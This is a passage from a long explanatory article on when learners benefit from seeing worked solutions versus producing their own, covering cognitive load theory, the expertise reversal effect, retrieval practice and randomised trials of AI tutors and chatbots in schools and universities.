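The prediction about the delayed test would be false if readers did at least as well as the other group in a study large enough to detect a meaningful difference. Equal scores on an immediate test would not refute it, because the theory predicts that the difference will appear later. Researchers would also need to show beforehand, for example with a pretest, that the students could do the problems. Otherwise, defenders of the theory could explain away any failed prediction by saying that the difficulty was undesirable for those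 students. Critics say that failed predictions of cognitive load theory can similarly be explained away.

The other two predictions can fail independently. If readers accurately predicted their low scores, they would still have learned less, but fluency would not have made them overconfident. Boedeker and colleagues' results make this more plausible for experienced students. If readers already did worse during practice, there would be no trade-off between performance and learning, and the solutions might be wrong or confusing.

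These predictions apply when reading a solution replaces the student's own attempt. They do not apply when the student tries the problem before reading the solution, as the Harvard students did, or solves a similar problem from memory the day after reading it.

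## How complexity and prior knowledge decide which effect appears

Cognitive load theory predicts that beginners who read a solution will later do better than those who had to produce one, while research on generation seems to predict the reverse. Experiments have supported both predictions, but usually with different materials. Studies of worked examples have mostly used problems that the students could not yet solve, and studies of generation have mostly used words and simple facts. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2015) proposed in *The Worked Example Effect, the Generation Effect, and Element Interactivity* that this difference explains the conflict.

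They argue that the result depends on how many interacting elements the particular student has to keep in mind at once. When there are many, producing a solution overloads working memory, so the student learns more from seeing one. When there are few, the student has enough working memory to produce the answer, and a finished solution removes the benefit of doing so.

Schemas reduce the number of elements that interact for a student, so the proposal recommends that a beginner read the solution to (a + b)/c = d and that an experienced student solve the equation. It also treats easy material and a knowledgeable student as equivalent, because few elements interact in either case.

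Even a beginner should generate answers when learning 500 words of a foreign language, because the student can learn each word separately.

### The expertise reversal effect

If knowledge lowers the count, guidance that helps beginners should stop helping as they learn more, and may eventually do harm. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that "expertise" here means narrow knowledge of a specific task, not professional standing. A pupil who studied trigonometry last term can count as an expert in it.

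Some of the best evidence comes from experiments that followed the same people as they learned. *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect* describes a series of these experiments, in which Kalyuga and colleagues trained technical apprentices intensively in engineering. At first the apprentices learned more from diagrams with written explanations than from diagrams alone. After training, this advantage shrank and the diagrams alone became more effective. In another experiment, apprentices learned to write equations for relay circuits. Worked examples were better at first, but after more training the apprentices learned more by exploring the task themselves.

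The effect also appears outside engineering and mathematics. Readers who knew little about Shakespeare did better with modern English explanations line by line, while Shakespeare experts did better with the same explanations in footnotes. Students who kept learning journals wrote better entries with prompts at first, but by the end of the first semester those without prompts were writing better ones.

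Van Gog, Paas and van Merriënboer compared worked examples that showed only the steps with examples that also gave the reason for each step. After two practice sessions, students who had started with the reasons and then moved to the steps alone did better than students who received the reasons throughout. An explanation that helps at first can therefore get in the way later.

The effect has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, guidance helps beginners and makes little or no difference to more knowledgeable students, so unnecessary guidance only wastes their time. In the strong form, guidance makes the more knowledgeable students learn less. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller expect the strong form mainly when the two groups differ widely in knowledge.

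Cognitive load theorists use redundancy to explain why a correct solution can impair learning for students who already know the method. These students still have to read the solution and match it to what they know, which adds elements they would not otherwise have to consider. Research on generation suggests a simpler reason, that these students miss the chance to strengthen their memory by producing the answer. Both explanations predict the same test scores, so we cannot tell from a reversal alone which is right.

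Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a 2025 meta-analysis of 176 effect sizes from 60 studies. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports that students with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.505). Students with more knowledge learned more with low support, by a slightly smaller margin (d = −0.428; the minus sign means high support did worse). On average, the studies found the strong form of the effect.

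The effect was largest in higher education and smaller in languages and the humanities. Few of the studies took place in primary schools. The eLearning Coach reports 5,924 participants and a stronger effect from helping novices than from withholding help from experts. A teacher who is unsure of a student's prior knowledge therefore has some reason to err on the side of helping, although the two average effects are close.

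A teacher cannot tell from these averages where one effect gives way to the other. Prior knowledge and support both vary by degrees, as Learning and the Brain points out, and a student with "high" knowledge in one study might have "low" knowledge in another.

### The 2016 trigonometry experiment

Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller's 2015 geometry experiments fitted the proposal. In the first, students learned complex material better from worked examples and simple material better by generating it. In the second, more knowledgeable students learned both kinds better by generating them. The same researchers' *Relations Between the Worked Example and Generation Effects on Immediate and Delayed Tests* tests the proposal more directly, because it compares simple and complex tasks, and less and more knowledgeable students, in a single experiment. It also adds a test after a week.

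The participants attended a secondary school in Chengdu, China. The analysis included 44 novices in Year 10, who had not studied trigonometry in class, and 50 pupils in Year 11, who had studied the formulae and the method for simplifying expressions.

The simple task was to memorise ten formulae, such as sin(−A) = −sin A. All the students studied the list for ten minutes. For the next ten minutes, half of them studied it again, while the others saw only the names and had to write out the formulae. Everyone then had eight minutes to write down as many formulae as they could remember on a blank sheet.

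The complex task, which followed immediately, was to use the formulae to simplify expressions such as √2 sin(α + π/4). After another ten minutes with the list, one group received two worked examples, each followed by a similar problem to solve. The other group had to solve all four problems without examples. Both groups then took a test of five similar problems. The researchers dropped one problem from the test because most students had solved it, leaving a maximum of 12 marks.

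A week later, 34 of the novices and 46 of the advanced pupils took the same tests again. In the table, "shown" means students reread the formulae or studied worked examples, and "generated" means they wrote the formulae themselves or solved every problem.

| Students and task | Immediate, shown | Immediate, generated | One week, shown | One week, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, formulae | 70% | 71% | 45% | 66% |
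| Novices, problems | 22% | 11% | 20% | 12% |
| Advanced, formulae | 88% | 97% | 88% | 96% |
| Advanced, problems | 77% | 83% | 76% | 84% |

On the immediate test, guidance helped the novices (d = 0.87) and generation helped the advanced pupils (d = 0.59). These figures are not quite comparable, because the advanced pupils' figure is for both tasks combined. The novices' figure corresponds to the gap on the problems alone, since they scored almost the same on formulae whether they reread or generated.

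After a week, the novices who had generated the formulae remembered many more of them (d = 0.83), but those who had studied worked examples still did better on the problems (d = 0.65). The formula results match what research on desirable difficulties predicts, with no difference at first and a large one later. The advanced pupils again did better after generating, by a similar amount on both tasks.

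The pattern fits the proposal, but the crucial result is weak. Only 17 novices in each group took the delayed test, and their scores on the problems differed by less than one mark out of 12. If worked examples made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time (p = .06), just above the usual limit of 5%. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller note that they had predicted the direction of the difference, which could justify a more lenient test. But the novices who studied examples scored only about 20%, so most of them did not learn to solve these problems.

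The test of problem solving was also unreliable for the advanced pupils. Cronbach's alpha runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when students who do well on one question also do well on the others. It was 0.49 on the immediate test and 0.29 a week later, below the 0.7 that researchers usually want. According to the paper, alpha was low because these pupils tended to solve a problem completely or score nothing. An unreliable test is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one, but it makes the size of the advantage uncertain.

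According to the paper, the researchers reassigned students between tasks, so about half of those who had reread the formulae then had to solve problems without examples, and vice versa. But the main analysis seems to treat each student as having had the same level of guidance in both tasks. This makes the comparisons within a single task easier to trust than the statistics that combine both tasks.

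The two tasks differ in more than complexity. Students generating a formula had to recall something they had read minutes earlier, whereas novices solving a problem had to work out a procedure that nobody had taught them. Having something to retrieve may be why generation helped with the formulae but not with the problems. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller reply that both tasks require students to store information in long-term memory, so only complexity separates them. This claim comes from their theory, and the experiment does not test it.

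Carvalho, Rachatasumrit and Koedinger (2022) propose in *Learning depends on knowledge* that the important difference is between facts and skills. To learn a fact, such as the formula for the area of a shape, a person only has to remember it. To learn a skill, such as calculating areas, the person has to work out which features of the examples matter and apply them to new cases. In their view, retrieval strengthens memory for facts, and examples direct attention to the features that matter for a skill.

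They tested this with four geometrical shapes. Some participants learned the formulae and others learned to calculate areas. For each shape, participants either saw one example and then practised three times, or alternated between two examples and two practice attempts. Nobody received feedback. As predicted, more practice was better for learning facts (the formulae) and more examples were better for learning skills (calculating areas), with d = 0.38 for the interaction.

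This result does not rule out the complexity account, because calculating an area also involves more interacting elements than recalling a formula. The final test came after only 30 trivia questions, so the experiment is also weak evidence about retention over days. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to include complex facts and simple skills. In the most common teaching case, where beginners face an unfamiliar procedure, both accounts support showing them how to carry it out.

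### Whether retrieval practice fails on complex material

In 2015, Tamara van Gog and Sweller extended the complexity argument to retrieval practice. They argued that its advantage over restudying shrinks, and may disappear, as element interactivity rises. According to Matuschak's notes, Chen, Castro-Alonso, Paas and Sweller went further in 2018 and suggested that desirable difficulties in general may be undesirable for material with many interacting elements.

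Van Gog and Sweller relied partly on experiments in which students studied worked examples, for instance on finding faults in electrical circuits, and then either studied more examples or practised solving problems. Practice gave no clear advantage later. They also cited an experiment by de Jonge and colleagues with a long text on black holes. Filling in missing words was no better than rereading when the sentences were in their normal order, but it slowed forgetting when the sentences were scrambled. Van Gog and Sweller suggested that recall helps people connect separate pieces of information, which is less useful when the material already connects them.

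Jeffrey Karpicke and William Aue replied that the argument had no objective measure of complexity. Van Gog and Sweller had rated the materials by judgement, and counted writing a summary as a simple task although it requires people to relate many ideas. Karpicke (2025), in *Retrieval-based learning*, adds that the studies with worked examples did not vary complexity, so the same form of practice might have failed with simple material too.

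Karpicke and Aue blamed the form of practice. Filling in a single word does not require a student to combine ideas, and a student who solves a problem right after reading a nearly identical example may have little to retrieve. They also argued that the worked-example experiments, taken together, pointed to a small benefit of practice, about 0.19 standard deviations, although the margin of error just included zero.

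Other experiments found clear benefits with connected material. Karpicke cites one by Chan, in which retrieval practice helped whether the sentences of a text were in order or scrambled. In another, by Karpicke and Blunt, retrieval practice helped equally with texts that listed facts and texts that described the steps of a process. Karpicke accepts that two conflicting studies of sentence order do not settle whether order matters. In *The Status of the Testing Effect for Complex Materials*, which addresses the wider dispute, Rawson (2015) concluded that students should still use practice tests to learn complex material, but that researchers need to find out when the benefits are limited.

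The timing of the test also matters. According to Matuschak's notes on three experiments by Leahy, Hanham and Sweller, students who kept studying examples did better on immediate tests, but those who had practised were slightly ahead after a week. The one-week difference was not statistically significant. Rawson argued that it would have been significant under a more lenient statistical test, which earlier research justified. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller later made the same argument about their own borderline result to support the other side.

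Karpicke and Rawson have the stronger case on learning from texts, where several experiments contradict the claim that complexity removes the benefit of retrieval practice. There is less evidence on problem solving, and it remains plausible that retrieval helps a little or not at all. But none of these experiments shows that beginners should practise retrieval instead of seeing a solution, because all the students had first studied the material. Karpicke himself says that retrieval helps most when learners can succeed with relatively little support. A student who has never seen how to simplify √2 sin(α + π/4) cannot do this, but may be able to after a few examples.

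### Whether students should attempt a problem first

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, argues that students should often try a problem before a teacher shows them the solution. In his method, productive failure, students work on a problem before learning its standard solution, which they usually fail to find, and then receive instruction. For example, they might try to invent a measure of how consistently a footballer scores before the teacher introduces standard deviation. Kapur expects the attempt to bring relevant knowledge to mind, reveal what the students do not know and help them see why the standard method has the form it does.

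Cognitive load theory suggests explaining first, because attempting a problem before the explanation forces beginners to search for a method. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller tested this with children aged about ten in lessons on the energy efficiency of light bulbs. The children did better when the explanation came before the problem solving.

Supporters of productive failure can reply that the method needs problems students can partly solve with what they already know, so that the teacher can compare their attempts with the standard solution. They can also note that Kapur found the main advantages in conceptual understanding and transfer, not in carrying out procedures. Critics can answer that this restriction on problems, like the condition on desirable difficulties, makes it easy to explain away negative results.

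Some of the evidence that failed attempts can help comes from simpler material. Karpicke describes experiments in which people saw a word such as "tide" and guessed which word was paired with it before seeing the answer, "beach". They almost always guessed wrong, yet remembered the pair better than people who had only studied it. But a pair of words has few interacting elements, so the result does not show that beginners benefit from attempting a complex problem.

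In the Harvard physics experiment, students who attempted harder problems first learned more, but they had help from classmates and the instructor, so an unaided attempt might not work as well.

An early attempt seems worth making if students can start on the problem and the teacher stops them before they are just guessing. Both sides give students the full explanation in the end, so productive failure supports delaying a solution but not withholding it permanently.

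### When to show, fade or withhold a solution

Guidance helps at first but may later do harm, so a teacher can remove it gradually, which is called fading. To teach students to solve (a + b)/c = d for a, the first example might show both steps, multiplying by c and then subtracting b. The next could show the multiplication and leave the subtraction to the student. The student would then solve a similar equation alone. Each change gives the student more to produce as the number of interacting elements falls.

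Fading depends on knowing what the student can do. Learning and the Brain recommends starting a unit with questions that reveal prior knowledge. Students still need to see the steps they cannot start, but not those they can already complete.

The table below applies the proposal to a student who will later have to work without help. A task is "complex" if many of its elements would interact for a beginner. The predictions for complex tasks are best supported for students who know nothing about the method or know it well, because researchers usually compare groups that differ clearly in knowledge.

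| What the student knows | Simple task, such as memorising a formula | Complex task, such as simplifying an expression |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about it yet | Show the answer once, then withhold it and ask for recall | Show full solutions, each followed by a similar problem |
| Part of it | Withhold the answer until the student has tried to recall it | Fade the solution, leaving out the steps the student can produce |
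| Most or all of it | Withhold the answer, except to correct mistakes | Withhold the solution until the student has solved the problem |

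## What AI-generated solutions have done to learning in trials

Teachers or researchers wrote the solutions in most of the experiments behind these recommendations. Since 2023, researchers have also run trials in which an AI system supplies the solutions and students largely decide how to use it. Once they had to work alone, students who had received AI help did worse than other students in some of these trials and better in others.

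When students do worse, not having produced their own answers is only one possible cause. They may also have become quicker to give up on a problem, spent less time on the material, or stopped going to class because they expected the AI system to make up for it. Anyone designing a tutor needs to know which of these happened. A tutor that withholds the answer makes students produce their own, but it does nothing for those who have stopped going to class.

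### Full answers compared with hints

The best-known trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two maths tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11. The journal PNAS published the study in 2025.

In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher first reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Pupils then practised, and finally took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades.

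Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, some also had an open chat similar to ChatGPT, and some also had a version that gave hints. The instructions for the hint version contained the correct solution and common mistakes, and directed the system to guide pupils without giving away the answer. The school assigns pupils to ordinary classes at random, so the groups should have been similar at the start. The table shows the average scores, with those of the two AI groups adjusted for factors such as earlier grades.

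| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Open chat | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The open chat raised pupils' practice scores by 48% and the hint version by 127%, but neither raised their exam scores. Pupils who had used the open chat scored 17% lower in the exam than the comparison group, or about five marks out of 100. The tiny difference between the hint group and the comparison group could easily be due to chance.

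Bastani and colleagues found that absences were similar in all three groups and the sessions were equally long, so neither attendance nor lesson time explains the loss. They also controlled for pupils' grades from the previous year, but these do not measure how well a pupil knew the particular topic.

A more serious possibility was that the chat's wrong answers caused the exam loss. When the researchers sent the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, the open chat answered correctly only 51% of the time. Current AI systems make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics. If these mistakes had misled pupils, the exam loss should have been greatest on problems resembling those the chat usually got wrong. The researchers found no such pattern for logical mistakes, which were by far the more common kind. Logical mistakes did lower practice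 scores sharply, as one would expect if pupils were copying. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils mainly used the chat as a "crutch".

On problems that the chat always solved correctly, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 marks out of 100, with a margin of error that included zero. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how correct answers affect learning. Also, only the hint tutor had the correct solutions and the teachers' advice, so some of its advantage may come from being accurate rather than from withholding answers.

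Research on desirable difficulties predicted most of these results. Practice scores went up and unaided scores went down, but pupils did not notice. Pupils with the open chat did not think they had learned less, and those with hints believed the tutor had improved their exam scores.

However, the loss came sooner than the theory predicts. Roediger and Karpicke's rereaders fell behind only after a delay, but the Turkish pupils were behind by the end of the session. Pupils who copy an answer without following the steps don't learn them, so the loss probably reflects a failure to learn rather than forgetting.

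Cognitive load theory made no clear prediction for this trial. The pupils had just watched a teacher solve examples, so they were not complete beginners, and solutions that are wrong half the time cannot serve as worked examples.

*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), from the Technical University of Munich, reports a similar comparison in programming. A team led by Patrick Bassner gave 275 students a programming task. Some had Iris, an AI tutor that gives hints but withholds full solutions, others had unrestricted ChatGPT, and the rest had ordinary web resources. Both AI groups scored higher on the task than the web group, but they showed no significant difference in conceptual understanding.

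The students with AI also reported lower cognitive load and less frustration. Nothing in the results suggests that they used the spare working memory to study the solutions. But they did not learn measurably less, even when they could get complete answers, although research on desirable difficulties would have predicted that they would, at least on a later test.

The university still warns that unrestricted AI leads students into a "comfort trap", in which smooth progress hides weaker learning. The results it reports support a narrower claim, that only the hint-giving tutor made students more interested in the work for its own sake.

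### After the AI system is removed

An exam mark doesn't show whether a student tried and failed or gave up early. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in three online experiments. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States.

In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some of them had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and because wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers treated skipping as a sign of low persistence.

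The second experiment repeated this with a pretest, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The table shows the results for the final three problems, when participants no longer had the assistant.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
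|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment is the most informative because the first had a flaw. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but anyone with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the remaining control group was probably better at fractions to begin with. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on the pretest and lost similar shares of both groups. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

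Giving up accounts for at most about half of the gap in each experiment, even assuming people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The AI groups also gave more wrong answers, perhaps because they tried less hard on the problems they attempted or because they had missed useful practice. Everyone saw the correct solution after a mistake, but people who copied correct answers made few mistakes to learn from. Some of the gap may therefore come from improvement in the control group.

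How people used the assistant seemed to affect how well they did afterward. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, so prior skill does not explain the difference.

But participants chose how to use the assistant, and their choice probably reflects their motivation. The 37 people who said they had not used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group, although neither group had any help. Most likely, unusually determined people chose to work alone. Similarly, people already in a hurry may have been more likely to ask for answers.

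Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest two ways in which AI help could reduce persistence. People who get answers in seconds may start to find unaided work slow and tiring. They may also have fewer chances to discover what they can do alone. The experiments did not test either idea. They also do not show whether the effect lasts until the next day, because the final problems followed immediately. Participants received the same pay however they answered, whereas a student in an exam has a reason to keep trying.

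Because the participants already knew how to work with fractions, both theories predicted that the AI groups would solve fewer problems. Neither theory is mainly about motivation, so they didn't predict that people would skip more problems.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) report an experiment with 55 computing students in Sydney, most of them early in their studies. The students had 30 minutes for three short programming tasks, using either ChatGPT or Google search without AI features. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks, and the Google group scored 69%. Both groups then answered ten questions about the work from memory. The ChatGPT group scored 41%, compared with 53% for the Google group. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%.

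The gap already existed when the students finished, and it did not grow significantly. If using ChatGPT had only kept students from strengthening their memories, they should have forgotten more than the others over the two days. As in Turkey, they seem instead to have taken in less at the start. Just after the session, 85% of the students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. However, many of the questions were about such details, and a student who forgets a line that ChatGPT wrote may still be able to program. Bergh and Vassar also found that students' earlier programming experience made no significant difference to the scores.

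André Barcaui's trial *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025) tested undergraduates after a much longer delay of 45 days. Those who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5%, compared with 68.5% for those who had studied without it. Research on desirable difficulties predicts this result for delayed tests. However, a single late score does not show whether the ChatGPT group forgot more or had learned less in the first place.

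### Trials in which students learned more with AI

Ordinary chatbots do not always impair learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. The researchers randomly chose who could use AI tools. Everyone then took a short multiple-choice test without help.

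On a test taken without help, students in the control group answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and those who had been given AI access scored 6.7 percentage points higher (0.27 standard deviations). A week later, again without help, the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead, and the essays they wrote that day were clearer and more relevant to the question. Some of the first gain may come from cheating, since students with AI access broke the test rules more often, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share.

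The AI tools had taken over work that the test did not measure. Students with access spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information, but their total learning time did not change. They most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. Cognitive load theory predicts that beginners will benefit from clear explanations, and these students did. Research on desirable difficulties gives some reason to expect the opposite, because students generate less of the material themselves when they write less of an essay. If writing less reduced these students' learning, the extra reading more than made up for it.

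Contractor and Reyes also compared students who mainly worked with the AI tools, for example by asking for explanations, with students who had the tools do the work. The first group kept their gains on the test a week later. The second group handed in better essays in the first session but lost this advantage when they had to write alone. Students again chose how to use the tools, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

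Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, compared immediate and delayed access to an AI tutor among 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good results. One group had only a textbook, another could use the tutor after a period of reading alone, and a third could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did significantly better than those who had to read first. Reading without help is different from attempting a problem, so this does not refute Kapur's case for productive failure, but it does show that delaying help can lower scores.

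The trial closest to research on worked examples is *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, in which 274 people practised mathematics. Those who received worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people without help. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains, but the difference could be due to chance. Cognitive load theory predicts that worked solutions will help people who are still learning a method, and these results fit that prediction. They also suggest that AI-written solutions can teach just as well as human-written ones, provided that they are correct and the student studies them.

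*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in a Harvard physics course, where students learned more in less time with a purpose-built AI tutor than in an active class. The comparison was demanding, because students had learned more from active classes than from lectures in the earlier Harvard experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues. But the researchers had designed the tutor around research on teaching, so the result is weak evidence about students who ask a general chatbot for answers. Kestin told the education journalist Jill Barshay that AI is well suited to introducing new material, since this requires little knowledge of the particular student. Under cognitive load theory, too, students should get the most guidance at the beginning.

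Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised maths scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils typically gain in a year. This figure covers the whole programme, including the teachers' part, so it cannot show whether finished solutions helped or harmed learning.

### Evidence from courses and homework

The University of Maryland ran a trial of its own AI assistant in autumn 2025, before deciding whether to offer it to all students. The assistant answered questions using each course's own materials. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses, while the others taught without it. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports results for 2,379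 undergraduates.

In courses where the researchers could compare sections, students with access received final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker. In the same-course comparison, participation on the course website, which includes discussion posts, assignments and quizzes, fell by 0.90 standard deviations, and students were active there on fewer days. Homework scores did not rise, so this trial did not show the usual pattern, in which students do better work with help and worse work without it.

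These losses seem too large for the amount of use. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had only one session. If all the harm had come from using it, and the same share of students used it in the matched sections, each user would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations. That would take a student from the middle of the class almost to the bottom. Bartanen therefore considers the findings implausible.

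Access might have harmed students who never opened the assistant. For example, an official AI tool on the course page might have encouraged some of them to use ChatGPT privately. The difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers randomised only 30 instructors, and a few strict graders or a few courses with little online activity could have produced a large difference. *AI Tutors in Higher Education*, a randomised trial of a similar assistant with about 450 undergraduates, found no significant effect.

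The university has drawn no firm conclusion either. Its provost, Jennifer King Rice, who co-authored the study, said, "We don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university has put the wider release on hold.

The trial also provides little evidence about finished solutions. Liu, Sweet and colleagues give a single combined figure for requests for information, explanations or solutions, which made up 73.8% of students' requests. Fewer than 1% of requests were for feedback on the student's own work. The assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had the guided mode switched on at the end of the term.

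Lower participation is consistent with the idea that students engage less with a course when they can ask an AI system instead. Users also more often reported asking their instructors fewer questions than non-users did. But participation here meant website activity, not class attendance, and another classroom experiment found higher engagement with AI. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, rojasc compared a course section that could use AI for a semester with a morning section that could not. The AI section did no better in supervised exams, but its students participated more in class activities and reported higher attendance.

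Records from ordinary homework cover far more students than trials do, but without random assignment. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues analysed ten years of data from ALEKS, an online maths platform that millions of students use each year. Their study-time data cover 3.2 million interactions from before and after ChatGPT's release, and they also examined placement test scores.

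Researchers compared word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are harder to hand over. After ChatGPT's release, FutureEd explains, students did worse on word problems in supervised exams but better on them when unsupervised. Their performance on graphing problems did not get worse. A general decline, for instance from missed schooling during the pandemic, should have affected both types of problem. The researchers could not see whether anyone used AI, but AI use explains the pattern better than any cause that would affect all mathematics. The records do not show whether students would have kept their skills if they had studied the AI's solutions instead of submitting them.

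Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their marks in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores fell by 18% on the high-school entrance exam and by 24% on the college entrance exam, and the full loss emerged only after about two years. This is some evidence that the harm builds up over time, which short experiments cannot show.

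However, the pupils chose when to start using AI, and The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* notes that they reported the starting dates themselves. The researchers compared each pupil's change with that of pupils who had not yet started. This removes fixed differences between pupils, but not the effect of anything else that changed around the time a pupil started. For example, a pupil who was losing interest in school might have turned to AI for homework and also studied less for exams.

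### How much is due to less time on the task

Less study time could explain several of these losses. In the Chinese data, homework time fell from 64 to 45 minutes. The Sydney students averaged 16.4 minutes on the tasks with ChatGPT and 24.1 without it, and the difference was largest on the hardest task. Rismanchian and colleagues also found that students spent less time on maths problems. Where AI did not reduce study time, as in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students learned more.

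Two trials do not fit this pattern. Harvard students learned more in less time, and Turkish pupils with the open chat learned less in sessions of the same length. The Turkish pupils may have spent less of that time thinking about the mathematics, but the exam results cannot show whether they did. Time is probably only a rough measure of how much a student does with the material, and a good tutor can get a student to do more in each minute.

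Bergh and Vassar did not compare students who spent equal time because the AI tool itself shortened the work, so adjusting for time would have removed part of the effect they wanted to measure. They would also have been comparing unlike students, since someone who takes 24 minutes with ChatGPT is probably using it differently from someone who takes ten. A better test would assign the time in advance and have students who finish early spend the rest of it on further problems. If the learning loss disappeared, the AI answers would have done harm mainly by letting students stop sooner.

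Barshay describes a trial of Goblins, an AI maths tutor, with 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The extra practice may have helped, but it was voluntary, so the pupils who did more of it may also have been keener to begin with.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) randomised which pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools would use Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor. Their maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. This is better evidence of a causal effect, but it doesn't separate the effect of the AI tutor from that of the website's ordinary exercises.

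### Which students gain and which lose

The trials so far offer little evidence that beginners gain most from AI-generated solutions and that knowledgeable students gain less or even lose, as the expertise reversal effect implies. Contractor and Reyes found that gains tended to be larger among students with higher grades and admission test scores, and in Sierra Leone the stronger pupils gained most. In Maryland, the estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

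These results don't contradict the theory, because they concern general achievement or family background, not knowledge of the task. A student with excellent grades may know nothing about carbon capture. Among such beginners, the stronger students may ask better questions and notice sooner when they haven't understood an explanation.

Few of the researchers measured how much participants already knew about the task, and those who did found little variation. Contractor and Reyes gave a five-question test beforehand, but had deliberately chosen topics that most students knew little about. In Sydney, nearly all the students had at most a year's experience with the programming language. Bastani and colleagues found little or no evidence of differences between kinds of pupil.

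A 2026 meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found that AI helped slightly more with solving problems than with acquiring knowledge, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cognitive load theory predicts a difference in this direction if solving problems involves more interacting elements.

None of these AI trials made the same comparison as Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller's trigonometry experiment. Researchers could run a direct test by repeating that experiment with AI-generated solutions and many more students.

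## How AI tutors limit the solutions they give

Tutors have to decide how much to explain, a problem that Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study computer tutors, named the assistance dilemma in 2007. Giving students information spares them a fruitless search, but they then produce less themselves. If the tutor withholds it, they get more practice but may get stuck and waste time or give up.

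LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes how much help to give students as a central dispute in the "education wars" between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery learning. LearnLab does not expect research to show that one side is right. The best amount of help depends on the lesson's goal and what the student already knows.

Human tutors also have to choose how much of a solution to give. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton of young children learning to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors instead demonstrated the whole assembly and then asked the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". A worked example also shows the whole solution, but it stays on the page, while the children probably had to remember the entire demonstration.

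### Hint ladders in earlier tutoring programs

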